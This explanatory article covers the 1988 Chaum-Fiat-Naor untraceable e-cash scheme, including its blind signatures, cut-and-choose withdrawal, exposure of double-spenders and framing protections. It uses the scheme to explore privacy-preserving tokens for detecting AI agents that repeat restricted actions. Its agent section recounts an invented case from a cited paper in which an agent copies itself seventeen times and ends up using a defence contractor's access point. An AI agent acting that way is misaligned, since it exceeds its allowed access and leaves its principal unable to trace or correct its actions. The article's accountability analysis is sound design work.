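# Electronic cash that exposes double-spenders, and what it suggests for detecting repeated actions by AI agents

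## What is untraceable electronic cash, and why compare AI agents to its spenders?

Untraceable electronic cash is digital money that a bank issues to named account holders and later redeems without learning which of them spent which coin. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the idea in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983). *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1990), which Chaum, Fiat and Naor presented at the Crypto '88 conference, describes a version that keeps customers anonymous unless they spend a coin twice. Spending a coin twice very probably gives the bank enough information to identify the customer's account.

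AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or sending email on a person's behalf, pose a similar problem. Website operators and regulators may want to catch an agent that does something more often than the rules allow, without recording everything that every user's agent does. The 1988 scheme met both demands for coins, but it is less clear whether it could meet them for agents' actions.

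### Coins that anyone can copy

A digital coin is a number, so anyone who holds one can copy it perfectly. If a customer, Alice, withdraws a one-dollar coin, keeps a copy, and pays two shops with it, she has double-spent the coin. The bank's digital signature on the coin does not prevent this, because the copy carries the same valid signature. *How to Make a Mint* (Law, Sabett and Solinas, 1997), an essay by employees of the US National Security Agency, therefore treats forgery and double-spending as separate abuses. A signature stops people from making coins that the bank never issued, but the bank needs a database of spent coins to catch the second use of a genuine one.

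Chaum and colleagues point out that older forms of payment avoid this problem in other ways. Banknotes are very hard to copy exactly. Credit cards are easy to overdraw, but they identify their holders, so the bank can sue for the debt or blacklist the card. However, Chaum (1985), in *Security Without Identification*, warned that such identification could lead to a "dossier society" in which computers infer people's habits, whereabouts and associations from records of ordinary purchases. A private digital coin can be copied exactly and doesn't identify its holder, so it lacks both of these protections against fraud.

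### Signing a number without seeing it

A digital signature scheme gives the signer two related keys. The signer signs messages with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature without the private key. Chaum's *Achieving Electronic Privacy* (1992) describes a simple currency that needs only digital signatures. Alice picks a random 100-digit number as the coin's serial number, and the bank signs it and debits her account. A shop that receives the coin sends it to the bank, which looks up the number in a list of spent coins. The signature prevents forgery, and the list prevents double-spending. But if the bank records the serial number at withdrawal, it will recognise it at deposit and learn where and when Alice spends her money.

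Chaum's remedy is the blind signature. The signer cannot see the message being signed and cannot later match it to the signing session. Chaum's 1985 article explains this with an analogy. Alice seals a slip of paper and a sheet of carbon paper in an envelope, and the bank stamps the outside. The carbon transfers the stamp to the slip, which Alice then takes out and spends. The bank has stamped many envelopes, so when a shop deposits the slip, the bank knows only that it came from one of them.

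The numerical version uses RSA, a signature scheme whose security depends on large numbers being hard to factor. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number n, called the modulus. In a toy example, the bank uses n = 55, which is 5 × 11. It publishes n and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 27 private. To sign a number, the bank raises it to the 27th power. To check the signature, anyone can cube it and should get the original number back. The two exponents undo each other because 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of 40, and 40 is (5 − 1) × (11 − 1). In effect, only the bank can take cube roots. But 55 is easy to factor, and anyone who does so can work out the private exponent, so real moduli have hundreds of digits.

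A coin consists of a serial number x and the cube root of f(x), where f is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but infeasible to run backwards. The programmer Hal Finney explains in *Detecting Double Spending* that f prevents forgery. If a coin were just a number and its cube root, a forger could pick 2, cube it, and present 8 and 2 as a signed coin. With f, the forger would also have to find an x for which f(x) is 8.

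Suppose that Alice's serial number gives f(x) = 7. Withdrawal and payment then go as follows.

1. Alice picks a secret random number, the blinding factor, here 3. She cubes it to get 27 and multiplies by 7. The product, 189, leaves a remainder of 24 on division by 55, and she sends 24 to the bank.
2. The bank raises 24 to the 27th power, gets 29, returns that number to Alice and debits her account by one dollar.
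3. Alice divides out the blinding factor. Dividing by 3 here means multiplying by 37, because 3 × 37 = 111 leaves a remainder of 1. Her result is 29 × 37 = 1,073, which leaves 28.
4. Alice pays the shop with x and 28. The shop computes 28³ = 21,952, finds the remainder 7, and sees that it equals f(x).

The method works because the cube root of a product is the product of the cube roots. The bank signed 3³ × 7, so its answer was 3 times the signature Alice wanted.

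At withdrawal the bank saw 24 and 29. At deposit it sees x and 28, and nothing connects the two pairs. A coin with the value 8 instead of Alice's 7 would also have produced 24 with a blinding factor of 42. In general, as Chaum notes, exactly one blinding factor fits each pairing of a withdrawal with a deposit, and Alice was equally likely to have chosen any of them. Even a bank with unlimited computing power and the help of every shop learns nothing from the numbers about who spent the coin.

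The bank may still learn something about the spender from the circumstances. If only one customer has withdrawn a coin this week, the first deposit identifies her, so Law and colleagues stress that the pool of coins must be large. They also note that because the bank signs blind, it cannot let the message state the coin's value, and must use one key for ten-dollar coins and another for fifty-dollar coins.

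### Checking before the sale or after it

Blinding hides who withdrew a coin but leaves its serial number intact, so the number repeats if Alice spends the coin twice. The consequences depend on when someone compares the numbers. In online checking, the shop asks the bank whether the coin has been used before handing over the goods. If it has, the bank rejects the payment, the shop keeps its goods, and there is no debt to collect. This requires a connection to a central record at every sale. Chaum thought this might be acceptable for large sums but "far too expensive" for someone buying a newspaper.

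In offline checking, the shop accepts the coin first and deposits it later. The bank discovers the fraud when the second shop deposits the coin, and by then Alice has goods from both shops. Jager (2025), in *The Digital Euro and Its Token-Based Offline Modality*, an expert opinion for the European Data Protection Board, concludes that no design can prevent this when payer and payee are both out of contact with the bank, unless their devices contain secure hardware that deletes each coin after it is spent. The owner is best placed to attack such hardware, because they have the device and plenty of time, and Jager cites a long series of successful attacks on secure chips.

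Without that hardware, the bank can only detect double-spending afterward. Detection is of little use if the coin is anonymous, because the bank refuses to pay the second shop and, as Law and colleagues observe, neither knows whom to pursue. Exposing cheats therefore matters mainly in offline systems. The 1988 scheme identifies them by making the payer answer a random query at each payment. The answers to two different queries together reveal the payer's account, but one answer alone reveals nothing about it. An online system can do without this, though merely refusing a coin doesn't penalize the cheat or stop them from trying again.

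### Untraceable and unlinkable

A payment is untraceable if nobody can match it to the person who withdrew the coin. Two payments are unlinkable if nobody can tell whether the same person made both. Payments can be untraceable but still linkable. In a 1994 mailing-list message, Hal Finney criticised a cash design by Okamoto and Ohta. As he understood it, each customer had a permanent licence number, which the bank could not connect to a name, and had to show it with every payment. The bank could therefore assemble a complete spending history for an unnamed person, which Finney thought "may be almost as bad" as knowing who it was.

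Jager explains that such histories are a concern because, over time, a pattern of linked payments may contain enough context to identify the payer. Basic blind-signature cash has both properties, because every coin gets its own random serial number and its own blinding factor. The distinction also applies to any record of software's behaviour. A log that lists an agent's actions under a permanent pseudonym does not name the user, but a few hundred entries about one household's errands might identify that household.

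### Agents as spenders

Chaum expected computers to do people's spending for them. The 1992 article describes pocket-sized "representatives" that hold their owners' cash and credentials, and predicts that owners "will be unable to disavow a representative's actions". Those devices showed their owner a summary of each payment and waited for approval. An AI agent, a program built around an AI model, has more latitude. It receives a goal and works out the steps itself, using tools such as a web browser. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives the example of a user who types a request for a pizza and leaves the agent to figure out which pizzerias are nearby, what is on the menu and how to check out. Cloudflare, whose business is protecting and delivering websites, expects agents to generate a growing share of web traffic.

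An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own memory and history. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) liken an instance to a single chat session, and note that instances of one system can behave differently because of their users' instructions, a malfunction or an attacker's interference. An action log is a record of what agents did, such as making payments, sending messages and running commands. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt observes that developers can build agents to log their actions automatically and in detail, but also that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

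One principal may have many instances of an AI agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open with an invented case set in 2030. Someone lets an agent fix a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no one can say which of them authorised the connection. They argue that the law's first task in such cases is to tie each action to a human principal.

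AI agents are most like electronic coins in that both can be copied. In the 1988 setting, the coin was data and the spender was a person with a bank account, whereas an agent is a spender that is itself data. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every copied agent its own new identifier, but a token or secret key in the original's memory is presumably copied too unless somebody prevents it. Two copies can then present the same token to two websites at the same moment. They may do so without any dishonest plan, because neither has a record of what the other has done.

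Speed makes late detection more harmful. In Cloudflare's illustration, a person clicks through a site at about one request every ten seconds, whereas an agent in a data centre might make five requests per second. A shop that compared serial numbers overnight in 1988 risked losing some merchandise, but a site that compared tokens overnight could find that many copies of an agent had used the same token thousands of times.

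Website operators also have trouble telling one user from another. They have long used internet addresses, browser details and similar clues to limit or block individual visitors. Agents from one platform share a small range of addresses and run on the same software and hardware, so these clues no longer separate an honest user from a malicious one. Cloudflare points out that if an operator blocks the whole platform after an attack, honest users, such as people ordering a pizza, lose access too.

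One answer is to identify every agent. Chan and colleagues propose giving each agent instance an ID that could link to its history of incidents and, in high-stakes settings, to its user. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes several such frameworks but says they are too new to assess. Full identification would address misuse the way credit cards do, and like credit cards it would create a dossier on each user, covering whatever they delegate to software. Cloudflare supports a standard for agents to declare which platform runs them, but says extending it to identify individual users would be an unacceptable privacy risk.

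Electronic cash suggests a different arrangement, in which an AI developer or a regulator would take the bank's place and issue each principal a fixed number of single-use tokens. An agent would attach a token to each restricted action, and the token would be recorded in a log. As long as the principal's agents, including copies, stayed within the limit, the log entries would not reveal who the principal was. If a token were used twice, the two entries together would identify the principal. Engineers have proposed similar systems for access to websites and for paid requests to AI models, but no published system appears to cover general logs of agents' actions. The question is whether such a log could protect principals whose agents follow the rules, identify those whose agents repeat an action they may take only once, and catch enough of the misuse that matters to be worth keeping.

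## How does the 1988 scheme hide honest spenders and identify double-spenders?

A simple blind-signed coin gives the bank no way to identify a double-spender. Chaum and colleagues solved this by building Alice's account number into the coin so that the bank cannot read it after one payment but almost certainly can after two. Because the bank signs the coin without seeing its contents, it also needs some assurance that Alice has put in her own account number.

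### Splitting an account number

The scheme hides the account number with an operation called exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕). XOR compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. Suppose that Alice's account number is 1011. She picks a random string of the same length, called a mask, say 0110, and computes

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

Neither half alone gives any information about Alice's account number. She chose the mask 0110 at random. The masked number 1101 could equally have come from account 0001 with the mask 1100, and each of the 16 possible account numbers has exactly one mask that would produce 1101. But anyone who holds both halves can compute 0110 ⊕ 1101 and get her account number, 1011.

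In the full scheme, Alice masks a longer string that combines her account number with a counter value, which is different for every candidate she ever prepares. Chaum (1990) notes in *One-Show Blind Signature Systems*, a patent on the same scheme, that the hidden string can identify a particular withdrawal as well as a customer. Below, "identity" means this whole string.

Alice must also fix both halves in advance, or she could invent a new one whenever a shop asked. She does this with a one-way function g that takes two inputs. If a is the mask, and c and d are two further random numbers, she computes

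x = g(a, c) and y = g(a ⊕ identity, d).

She can later reveal one half by disclosing the inputs that produced x or y. Anyone can check them by recomputing the output, while the other half stays hidden. A second one-way function, f, combines x and y into a single number, f(x, y), which replaces the simple coin's f(x).

### Withdrawing a coin

A coin with one such pair would expose a double-spender only half the time, because the second shop might ask for the same half as the first. Each coin therefore contains many pairs. The bank sets an even number k, called the security parameter, and a coin contains k/2 pairs. With k = 40, a withdrawal goes as follows.

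1. Alice prepares 40 candidates. For each one she picks new random values for a, c, d and a blinding factor r, computes x and y, and sends the bank the number r³ × f(x, y).
2. The bank picks 20 of the candidates at random and asks Alice to open them.
3. Alice discloses r, a, c and d for those 20. The bank already knows her account number and counter, so it can recompute each candidate and check that it contains the right identity. If any candidate fails, the bank stops.
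4. The bank multiplies the 20 unopened candidates together, takes the cube root of the product and sends it to Alice. It debits her account by one dollar and raises her counter by 40.
5. Alice divides out her 20 blinding factors. She is left with the cube root of the product of 20 values of f(x, y), and this single number is the coin.

In this kind of check, called cut-and-choose, one party prepares many sealed items, the other opens a random selection, and the two use the rest. The bank must leave the opened candidates out of the coin because it has seen both halves of each. It never sees inside the 20 it signs, but it trusts them because it chose at random which 20 to open.

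Alice then sorts the 20 pairs by the size of f(x, y), which determines which pair answers each of the shop's queries. Without a fixed order, she could rearrange the pairs at a second shop to reveal the same halves again. Chaum points out that sorting by an agreed rule saves her from sending the shop a separate commitment to the order.

### Paying a shop

To spend the coin, Alice sends it to Bob, a shopkeeper. Bob replies with a challenge of 20 random bits, one for each pair. If the bit is 1, Alice sends a, c and y, which reveals the mask. If it is 0, she sends x, a ⊕ identity and d, which reveals the masked identity.

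Either answer lets Bob work out both x and y. For example, if he has a and c, he computes x and uses the y that Alice sent. He then calculates f(x, y) for all 20 pairs, multiplies the results and checks that the product equals the cube of the coin. Only the bank could have taken that cube root, so Bob knows the coin is genuine and Alice's answers belong to it. He can hand over the goods without contacting the bank.

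Suppose Alice spends the same coin again at Charlie's shop. The table shows a miniature coin with four pairs, and her identity is 1011 in all of them.

| Pair | Mask | Masked identity | Bob's bit | Bob receives | Charlie's bit | Charlie receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 1101 | 1 | 0110 | 1 | 0110 |
| 2 | 1100 | 0111 | 0 | 0111 | 1 | 1100 |
| 3 | 0011 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
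| 4 | 1010 | 0001 | 1 | 1010 | 0 | 0001 |

Bob and Charlie each hold four halves, but neither has both halves of any pair. Together they have both halves of pairs 2 and 4. XORing 0111 with 1100, or 1010 with 0001, gives 1011.

### Depositing it and searching for duplicates

Bob later sends the bank the coin, his challenge and Alice's answers. The bank repeats his check and credits his account. It keeps the coin, the challenge and the half of each pair that Alice revealed.

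When Charlie deposits the same coin, the bank finds it already in its records. It compares the two challenges, picks a position where they differ and XORs the two halves to get Alice's account number. Chaum suggests ordinary methods for finding duplicates, such as a hash table that the bank updates with every deposit, or a periodic sort of all recent deposits. He also notes that the shops could keep the answers until the bank found a duplicate and asked the shops involved for them. The bank can detect the double-spending at any time after the second payment.

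In this basic version the result convinces only the bank, which knows every account number and could have fabricated the evidence itself.

### The odds of escaping

If Bob and Charlie happen to send the same challenge, Alice reveals the same halves twice and the bank learns nothing new. *Formal Analysis of E-Cash Protocols* (Dreier, Kassem and Lafourcade, 2015) points out that the two deposits would then be identical, so the bank would reject the second as a copy of the first. Alice would keep her anonymity and Charlie would not be paid.

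Two random strings of k/2 bits match with probability 2^(−k/2), which is 1 in 1,048,576 for k = 40. Chaum suggests 200 candidates, of which 100 go into the coin, for "quite high security", but says far smaller numbers may be enough in practice. With 100 pairs, the chance of a match is about 1 in 10³⁰.

Alice might also cheat at the withdrawal. Finney imagines her hiding the name "Bozo" in place of her own identity in some of the candidates. If the challenges differ only at those pairs, the bank will identify Bozo as the double-spender. Hirschfeld (1993), in *Making Electronic Refunds Safer*, observes that a single bogus candidate has an even chance of escaping inspection but probably won't help much, because the two challenges will almost certainly differ at some other pair. A customer who includes enough bogus candidates to matter will very probably get caught. Neither author calculates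 how these effects balance, but the calculation follows directly from the protocol.

Suppose that Alice falsifies m of the k candidates. Her plan works only if the bank opens none of them and the honest pairs in the coin then fail to expose her. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r items from n. The bank can choose k/2 candidates to open in C(k, k/2) ways, and C(k − m, k/2) of those avoid all the false ones. So the false candidates all escape with probability

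C(k − m, k/2) / C(k, k/2).

The coin then contains k/2 − m honest pairs. Bob's and Charlie's challenges must agree at all of them, which happens with probability 2^(−(k/2 − m)). Alice's overall chance is the product of the two probabilities.

This product is never larger than the 2^(−k/2) she would have had by preparing every candidate honestly. The first false candidate has a 1 in 2 chance of landing in the unopened half. If it does, it takes one of the unopened places, so the second has slightly less than a 1 in 2 chance, and the third less again. The probability that all m escape opening is therefore at most 2^(−m). Each false candidate that escapes leaves one fewer honest pair to expose her, which doubles her chance at the payment stage. Using m false candidates therefore raises her chance at that stage by a factor of 2^m, but reduces her chance of reaching it by a factor of at least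 2^m.

For k = 40, the numbers are:

| False candidates | Chance that all escape inspection | Chance that honest pairs do not expose her | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 524,288 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1 in 4.1 | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 1.08 million |
| 5 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 1.39 million |
| 10 | 1 in 4,588 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 4.7 million |
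| 20 | 1 in 138 billion | certain | 1 in 138 billion |

One false candidate leaves her odds exactly where they were, and every further one makes them worse.

The 1988 paper gives a bound that covers only the inspection and leaves a constant b unspecified. If more than a fraction ε of the candidates are malformed, the bank catches Alice with probability 1 − exp(−bεk). By the argument above, more than εk malformed candidates all escape with probability below 2^(−εk), so b can be the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

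These odds assume that Alice gets only one attempt. If the bank cancels a failed withdrawal and lets her start again, she can keep submitting batches with ten false candidates until one batch passes, which would take about 4,588 attempts on average. She could then spend the resulting coin twice with a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping exposure, about a thousand times better than before. Those are still poor odds for a one-dollar coin, but the bank has to limit or penalise failed withdrawals. Penalties may be hard to justify. Hirschfeld, discussing a similar fraud involving refunds, notes that a customer can blame a data error when a candidate fails inspection, or refuse to open the candidate and say that she has lost the data.

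### Why an honest spender's privacy is unconditional

If Alice spends each coin once, the bank and the shops in the 1988 scheme can't trace her coins to her, even with unlimited computing power, because everything they see fits every customer equally well. Many other cryptographic systems protect privacy only as long as some calculation remains too hard to carry out.

The blinding works as it did for the simple coin, and it requires every number to have exactly one cube root under the bank's modulus n. The scheme guarantees this by using an n for which φ(n), which was 40 in the toy example with n = 55, has no small odd factors.

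Unique cube roots also prevent the bank from marking the signatures it issues. Ivan Damgård presented another payment system at the same conference, with a proof that the bank learned nothing about a coin's number when signing it. Pfitzmann and Waidner (1992) showed in *How to Break and Repair a "Provably Secure" Untraceable Payment System* that the bank could still trace every payment, because the proof did not cover the signature, which the shop also sends to the bank. With one of the signature methods Damgård suggested, each signature was a list one entry longer than the last, so its length showed which withdrawal the coin had come from. In the 1988 scheme, the bank can return only one correct answer, and Alice can check it by cubing it.

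Alice's answers to the shop must hide her identity too. Where Bob's bit was 1, he has the mask a, and the identity appears only inside y = g(a ⊕ identity, d). The paper therefore requires that if the first input of g is held fixed and the second runs through all its possible values, each output comes up the same number of times. Then, for every account number, equally many values of d would have given the y that Bob received. Where the bit was 0, Bob has the masked identity, and x hides the mask in the same way.

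Chaum describes one way to build such a function. It scrambles each input separately and adds the results. The scrambling of the second input never turns two different values into the same one. Suppose we keep only the last digit of the sum, and x = 7. If the mask scrambles to 3, c must scramble to 4, and if the mask scrambles to 9, c must scramble to 8. Every possible mask has a value of c that fits it, so 7 gives no information about which mask Alice used.

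The random numbers c and d matter even against a bank with ordinary computers. Finney's walk-through omits them for simplicity, so y depends only on a ⊕ identity. A bank that received a and y could then compute y for each customer and counter value in its records and see which one matched. With a few million accounts, this would not take long. If y also depended on d, the bank would have to guess d too, and every customer would match for some value of d.

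Because of the same evenness, every false mask has some value of c that would produce the x already in the coin. If Alice could find that value, she could give Charlie a false half and escape exposure. The paper rules this out by requiring f and g to be collision-free, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. It also requires f to be "similar to a random oracle", a function whose outputs look randomly chosen, probably to prevent forgery. Alice can multiply coins she already has to get valid signatures on new numbers, and if f followed a simple arithmetic pattern, one of those numbers might pass as a new coin.

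Alice's privacy would therefore survive any advance in computing. Pfitzmann and Waidner describe the scheme's untraceability as unconditional, but its security as relying on a form of RSA. Someone who learned to factor the bank's modulus could forge coins but still could not work out who had spent earlier ones.

Unconditional privacy requires Alice's random numbers to be truly random. Chaum recommends a physical random number generator, though he accepts that software may be good enough in practice. If Alice's device generates all the numbers she needs from a short secret seed, a bank with enough computing power could try every seed.

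One variant of the scheme gives up some of this randomness so that the bank can cancel a whole batch of coins after Alice spends one of them twice. Her supposedly random values contain a pattern, which shops can recognise only with a key that the double-spending reveals. Chaum and colleagues acknowledge that her privacy is then only computational.

Neither version protects shops in this way. Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel (2025), in *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments*, a study by staff of Germany's central bank, note that the scheme makes honest payers untraceable but not the shopkeepers they pay. Bob has to identify himself to receive his money, so the bank knows how many coins he took and when he deposited them.

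### The price of repetition

Every additional pair halves a double-spender's chance of escape but adds two candidates to each withdrawal and another set of answers to each payment. Law and colleagues call the method conceptually simple but "not very efficient", because each coin needs two large numbers for every pair.

For a rough estimate of the data involved, suppose that the bank's modulus and every other value are 2,048 bits (256 bytes) long. With k = 40, Alice sends the bank 40 candidates and then four numbers for each of the 20 it opens, about 31 kilobytes. To pay, she sends the shop the coin and 60 other numbers, about 16 kilobytes. With the 200 candidates that Chaum's patent suggests, a payment would take about 77 kilobytes. The bank keeps the coin and 20 revealed halves, about 5 kilobytes, for as long as it wants to be able to catch a second use. A simple coin that the bank checks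 online is two numbers, or half a kilobyte.

These amounts are small for a modern phone, but they were a serious burden for the smart cards of 1988, and they recur with every coin. In *Disposable Zero-Knowledge Authentications and Their Applications to Untraceable Electronic Cash*, a paper for the following year's conference, Okamoto and Ohta name having to repeat the whole cut-and-choose procedure for each coin as one of the scheme's two major problems. A coin is also good for only one payment, so Bob has to deposit it and cannot spend it again, as Guiraud and colleagues note.

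### What remained unproved

Okamoto and Ohta also object that the assumptions under which the scheme is provably secure are unclear. Chaum and colleagues had themselves said that formal proofs "remain an open challenge". Their paper describes the properties that f and g should have, but it does not prove that a customer who could cheat the bank could also break RSA or find a collision. The odds calculated above, for a customer who falsifies candidates and hopes to go undetected, likewise assume without proof that she cannot forge signatures or find false answers that fit.

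Dreier and colleagues later analysed the protocol with ProVerif, a program that automatically searches for attacks on a protocol, assuming its cryptographic functions are ideal. It found no way for a dishonest bank and shop to tell which of two honest customers had made a payment, even if the bank and shop had seen both customers pay before. But it did find that Alice can double-spend without being identified if she correctly guesses which candidates the bank will open, prepares those honestly and falsifies the rest. ProVerif checks only whether an attack is possible, not how likely it is, and the chance of this one succeeding is 1 in 138 billion for k = 40. When the researchers restricted the analysis to properly formed coins, ProVerif confirmed that the bank could identify the double-spender.

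## Can the bank frame an honest spender, or a shop shield a dishonest one?

In the basic version of the 1988 scheme, two payments with the same coin would not convince a court that Alice cheated, because the bank could have invented both.

The bank knows Alice's account number and counter, so it can prepare 20 properly formed pairs by itself. It uses its private key to take the cube root of their product, which gives it a valid coin. It then makes up a challenge from Bob and a different one from Charlie. It can answer both because it knows both halves of every pair. If the bank controls two shops, or finds two that will lie for it, the records look exactly like those of a real double-spend. Chaum and colleagues accept that such a scheme cannot "have any legal significance".

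### Evidence the bank cannot invent

Their repair adds secrets that the bank can learn in only two ways. Alice now needs a signature key pair and a certificate showing that the public key is hers. For each of the 40 candidates, she picks two random numbers, z′ and z″, and the identity hidden in that candidate becomes her account number followed by both numbers. She then computes g(z′, z″) for each candidate, signs the list of 40 results and sends it to the bank.

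The bank opens 20 candidates as before, learns z′ and z″ for each, and checks them against the list. It cannot work out the other 20 pairs, because g is a one-way function. A single payment doesn't reveal them either, but wherever Bob's and Charlie's challenges differ, the bank recovers the whole identity string, including z′ and z″.

If Alice is honest, the bank therefore knows the inputs, or preimages, of exactly 20 values on her list. If it can show a judge 21, at least one came from a candidate it never opened, and Alice reveals those preimages only if she spends the coin twice. With k candidates, the bank must show k/2 + 1 preimages, which is 101 for the 200 candidates that Chaum's patent suggests. The judge checks Alice's signature on the list, applies g to the numbers and compares the results with the list. Two random 20-bit challenges differ in ten places on average, so a real double-spend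 usually gives the bank about 30 preimages. The bank can't use a coin it made up as evidence, because Alice never signed a list for it.

Alice must never let the bank choose twice from the same list. If the connection fails after she has opened 20 candidates, she has to start again with new candidates and a new list. If she kept the old list and the bank asked for a different 20, she would give it the extra preimages by opening them.

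The repair keeps Alice's privacy unconditional, but her protection against framing now depends on the bank being unable to forge her signature. She has some protection even if the bank learns to invert g, because many inputs to g give the same output and the bank would almost certainly find a pair of numbers different from hers. She could then produce her own pair, and two pairs with the same output would show that somebody had broken g. If Alice had double-spent, she could not use this defence, because the bank would have her original pair.

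Pfitzmann and Waidner proposed more direct evidence. Before withdrawing her fifth coin, Alice signs the statement "I have cheated with coin 5" and hides the signature in the coin in place of her account number. Spending the coin twice reveals the signed confession. Cut-and-choose could not check such a coin, because opening a single candidate would give the bank the confession. Alice and the bank instead run a general protocol for computing on secret inputs, which was too slow to be practical at the time.

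A bank can also cheat Alice by refusing a good coin and claiming she has already spent it. In an online version of their system, Pfitzmann and Waidner make each coin's number a public key, and Alice signs every payment order with the matching private key. If the bank claims that someone has already deposited the coin, a court can demand the earlier order from the bank.

### A shop that copies another shop's records

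Alice might also find a shop willing to help her. Suppose she pays Bob, then tells Charlie which challenge Bob sent and how she answered. Charlie deposits a copy of the transaction as though Alice had paid him. The two deposits reveal the same halves, so the bank cannot identify Alice. Two honest shops would almost never choose the same challenge, so the bank can be nearly certain that one of them is lying, but it can't tell which. If the bank pays whoever deposits first, Charlie can deposit before Bob, and Bob loses the price of his goods.

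Chaum and colleagues prevent this by giving every shop its own fixed challenge. Charlie's copy then contains Bob's challenge, so the bank rejects it. To make a valid deposit, Charlie needs Alice's answers to his own challenge, and those would expose her.

Any two shops' challenges must differ at many positions, because Alice may have got some false candidates past the bank's inspection. If Bob's and Charlie's challenges differed at only one position, a single false pair there would protect her, and one false candidate has an even chance of escaping inspection. If they differed at eight positions, she would need false pairs at all eight, and for k = 40 the chance that eight false candidates all escape is about 1 in 610.

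This requirement limits the number of shops. With 20-bit challenges, at most 256 shops can have challenges that all differ from one another in eight or more places. With 100 bits, more than seven billion shops can have challenges that differ in at least 20 places, and the chance that 20 false candidates all escape detection is below one in a million.

If Bob's challenge were fixed, Alice could spend a coin twice at his shop, since he would ask for the same halves both times. To prevent this, Bob must either keep a list of the coins he has accepted or keep part of his challenge random.

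### Cancelling a cheat's other coins

After the bank identifies Alice, she may still have many valid coins. A variant of the 1988 scheme lets the bank cancel them. In this variant, Alice withdraws a batch of coins at once, and her candidates form a table with one row for each coin and 40 columns. She picks a random key for each column and includes it in every identity string in that column.

She also uses the key to form c and d, the extra random inputs to g. Each now consists of a random number and the output of a one-way function applied to that number and the key. Anyone who has the key can check whether the two parts match, but to everyone else the whole value looks random.

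The bank opens 20 whole columns to check that Alice followed the rules, and the unopened part of each row becomes a coin. If she spends any coin twice, the bank recovers at least one identity string and the key inside it, and sends the key to every shop. Shops then refuse any payment in which c or d matches a blacklisted key.

This pattern makes Alice's privacy computational. A bank with unlimited computing power could take an honest payment and try every possible key until one matched. Coins from the same batch share their keys, so the bank could link them. Every account number still fits some value of d, but the bank could rule out an account number if no value that fits it has the right pattern. A bank with ordinary computers cannot do any of this unless it finds a weakness in the one-way functions.

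Blacklisting also affects Alice's past payments, because any shop that kept its records can test them against a published key and recognise earlier purchases she made with coins from the same batch. If she is falsely accused, she could therefore lose her remaining coins and the privacy of those purchases.

### Defining a false accusation

Pfitzmann, Schunter and Waidner (1995), in *How to Break Another "Provably Secure" Payment System*, argue that a ban on framing means little unless it specifies who judges the evidence. They would define it through a procedure involving the bank, a third party and possibly the accused. The bank must be able to convince any honest third party when a payer has double-spent, but no honest third party should accept the accusation if the payer has followed the protocol.

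*Compact E-Cash* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2006) turns this idea, which cryptographers call exculpability, into a formal game. An attacker plays the bank and all the shops, and chooses the bank's public key. It can make Alice withdraw wallets of coins and spend them, but no more often than the rules allow. The attacker wins if it produces a proof of her guilt that passes a public check. A scheme has weak exculpability if every feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

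Strong exculpability also protects people who have cheated. The attacker may now reset Alice's wallet to an earlier state, which makes her spend some coins twice, and it wins if it can convict her of double-spending any other coin. Under a scheme with only weak exculpability, a customer who reused one coin might have no defence against a claim that she reused a thousand. The signed lists in the 1988 repair appear to offer the stronger protection, because each list belongs to one withdrawal and the secrets from one coin reveal nothing about another, but Chaum and colleagues did not prove that they do.

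*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) extends both definitions to anonymous tokens that a user may show a fixed number of times per period. In the weak version, over-use reveals a value that only Alice could have computed, and anyone can match it to her public key. But once that value is revealed, it cannot show which token she reused. The strong version keeps a checkable proof with every use, so an outsider can examine the two uses of a particular token. Those proofs are reliable only if the issuer does not know a certain secret about the underlying mathematics, so a trusted third party has to generate some of the system's parameters.

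These definitions treat anyone who has Alice's secret key as Alice. In the words of *Compact E-Cash*, "a person is their secret key". If a thief copies her key and spends a coin twice, the resulting proof against Alice is valid.

### Proofs that failed

In 1994, Stefano D'Amiano and Giovanni Di Crescenzo presented a system, supposedly proven secure, in which people could pass coins from hand to hand. Each payer signed a message naming the coin and the recipient. When a coin reached the bank twice, the bank followed the signatures back and blamed anyone who had paid it out twice. Pfitzmann and colleagues showed how this could convict an honest person. Suppose Mallory pays Alice with the same coin twice, and Alice passes it on each time. Alice has then signed two payments with the same coin, so the bank would blame her for double-spending.

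Letting Alice prove that she also received the coin twice does not help. Mallory's two signatures cover the same coin and recipient, so they can be identical, and Alice appears to have only one receipt. The bank punishes her and does not investigate Mallory. A fresh transaction number in each signature would fix this by making the signatures different.

The bank could also use the tracing procedure to spy on honest customers. If the bank falsely announced that someone had deposited a coin twice, recipients would disclose who had paid them. Pfitzmann and colleagues conclude that an accuser should have to prove wrongdoing before asking anyone for sensitive information. They also broke a second system by Di Crescenzo, in which a bank and a payer working together could compute a recipient's secret key.

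Similar mistakes appeared in much later work. *Zero-Knowledge Arguments for Lattice-Based PRFs and Applications to E-Cash* (Libert, Ling and colleagues, 2017) presents electronic cash designed to withstand quantum computers. Its security is based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Each payment includes a serial number and an exposure tag that hides the spender's identity behind a secret mask. Two tags from the same coin let the bank remove the mask.

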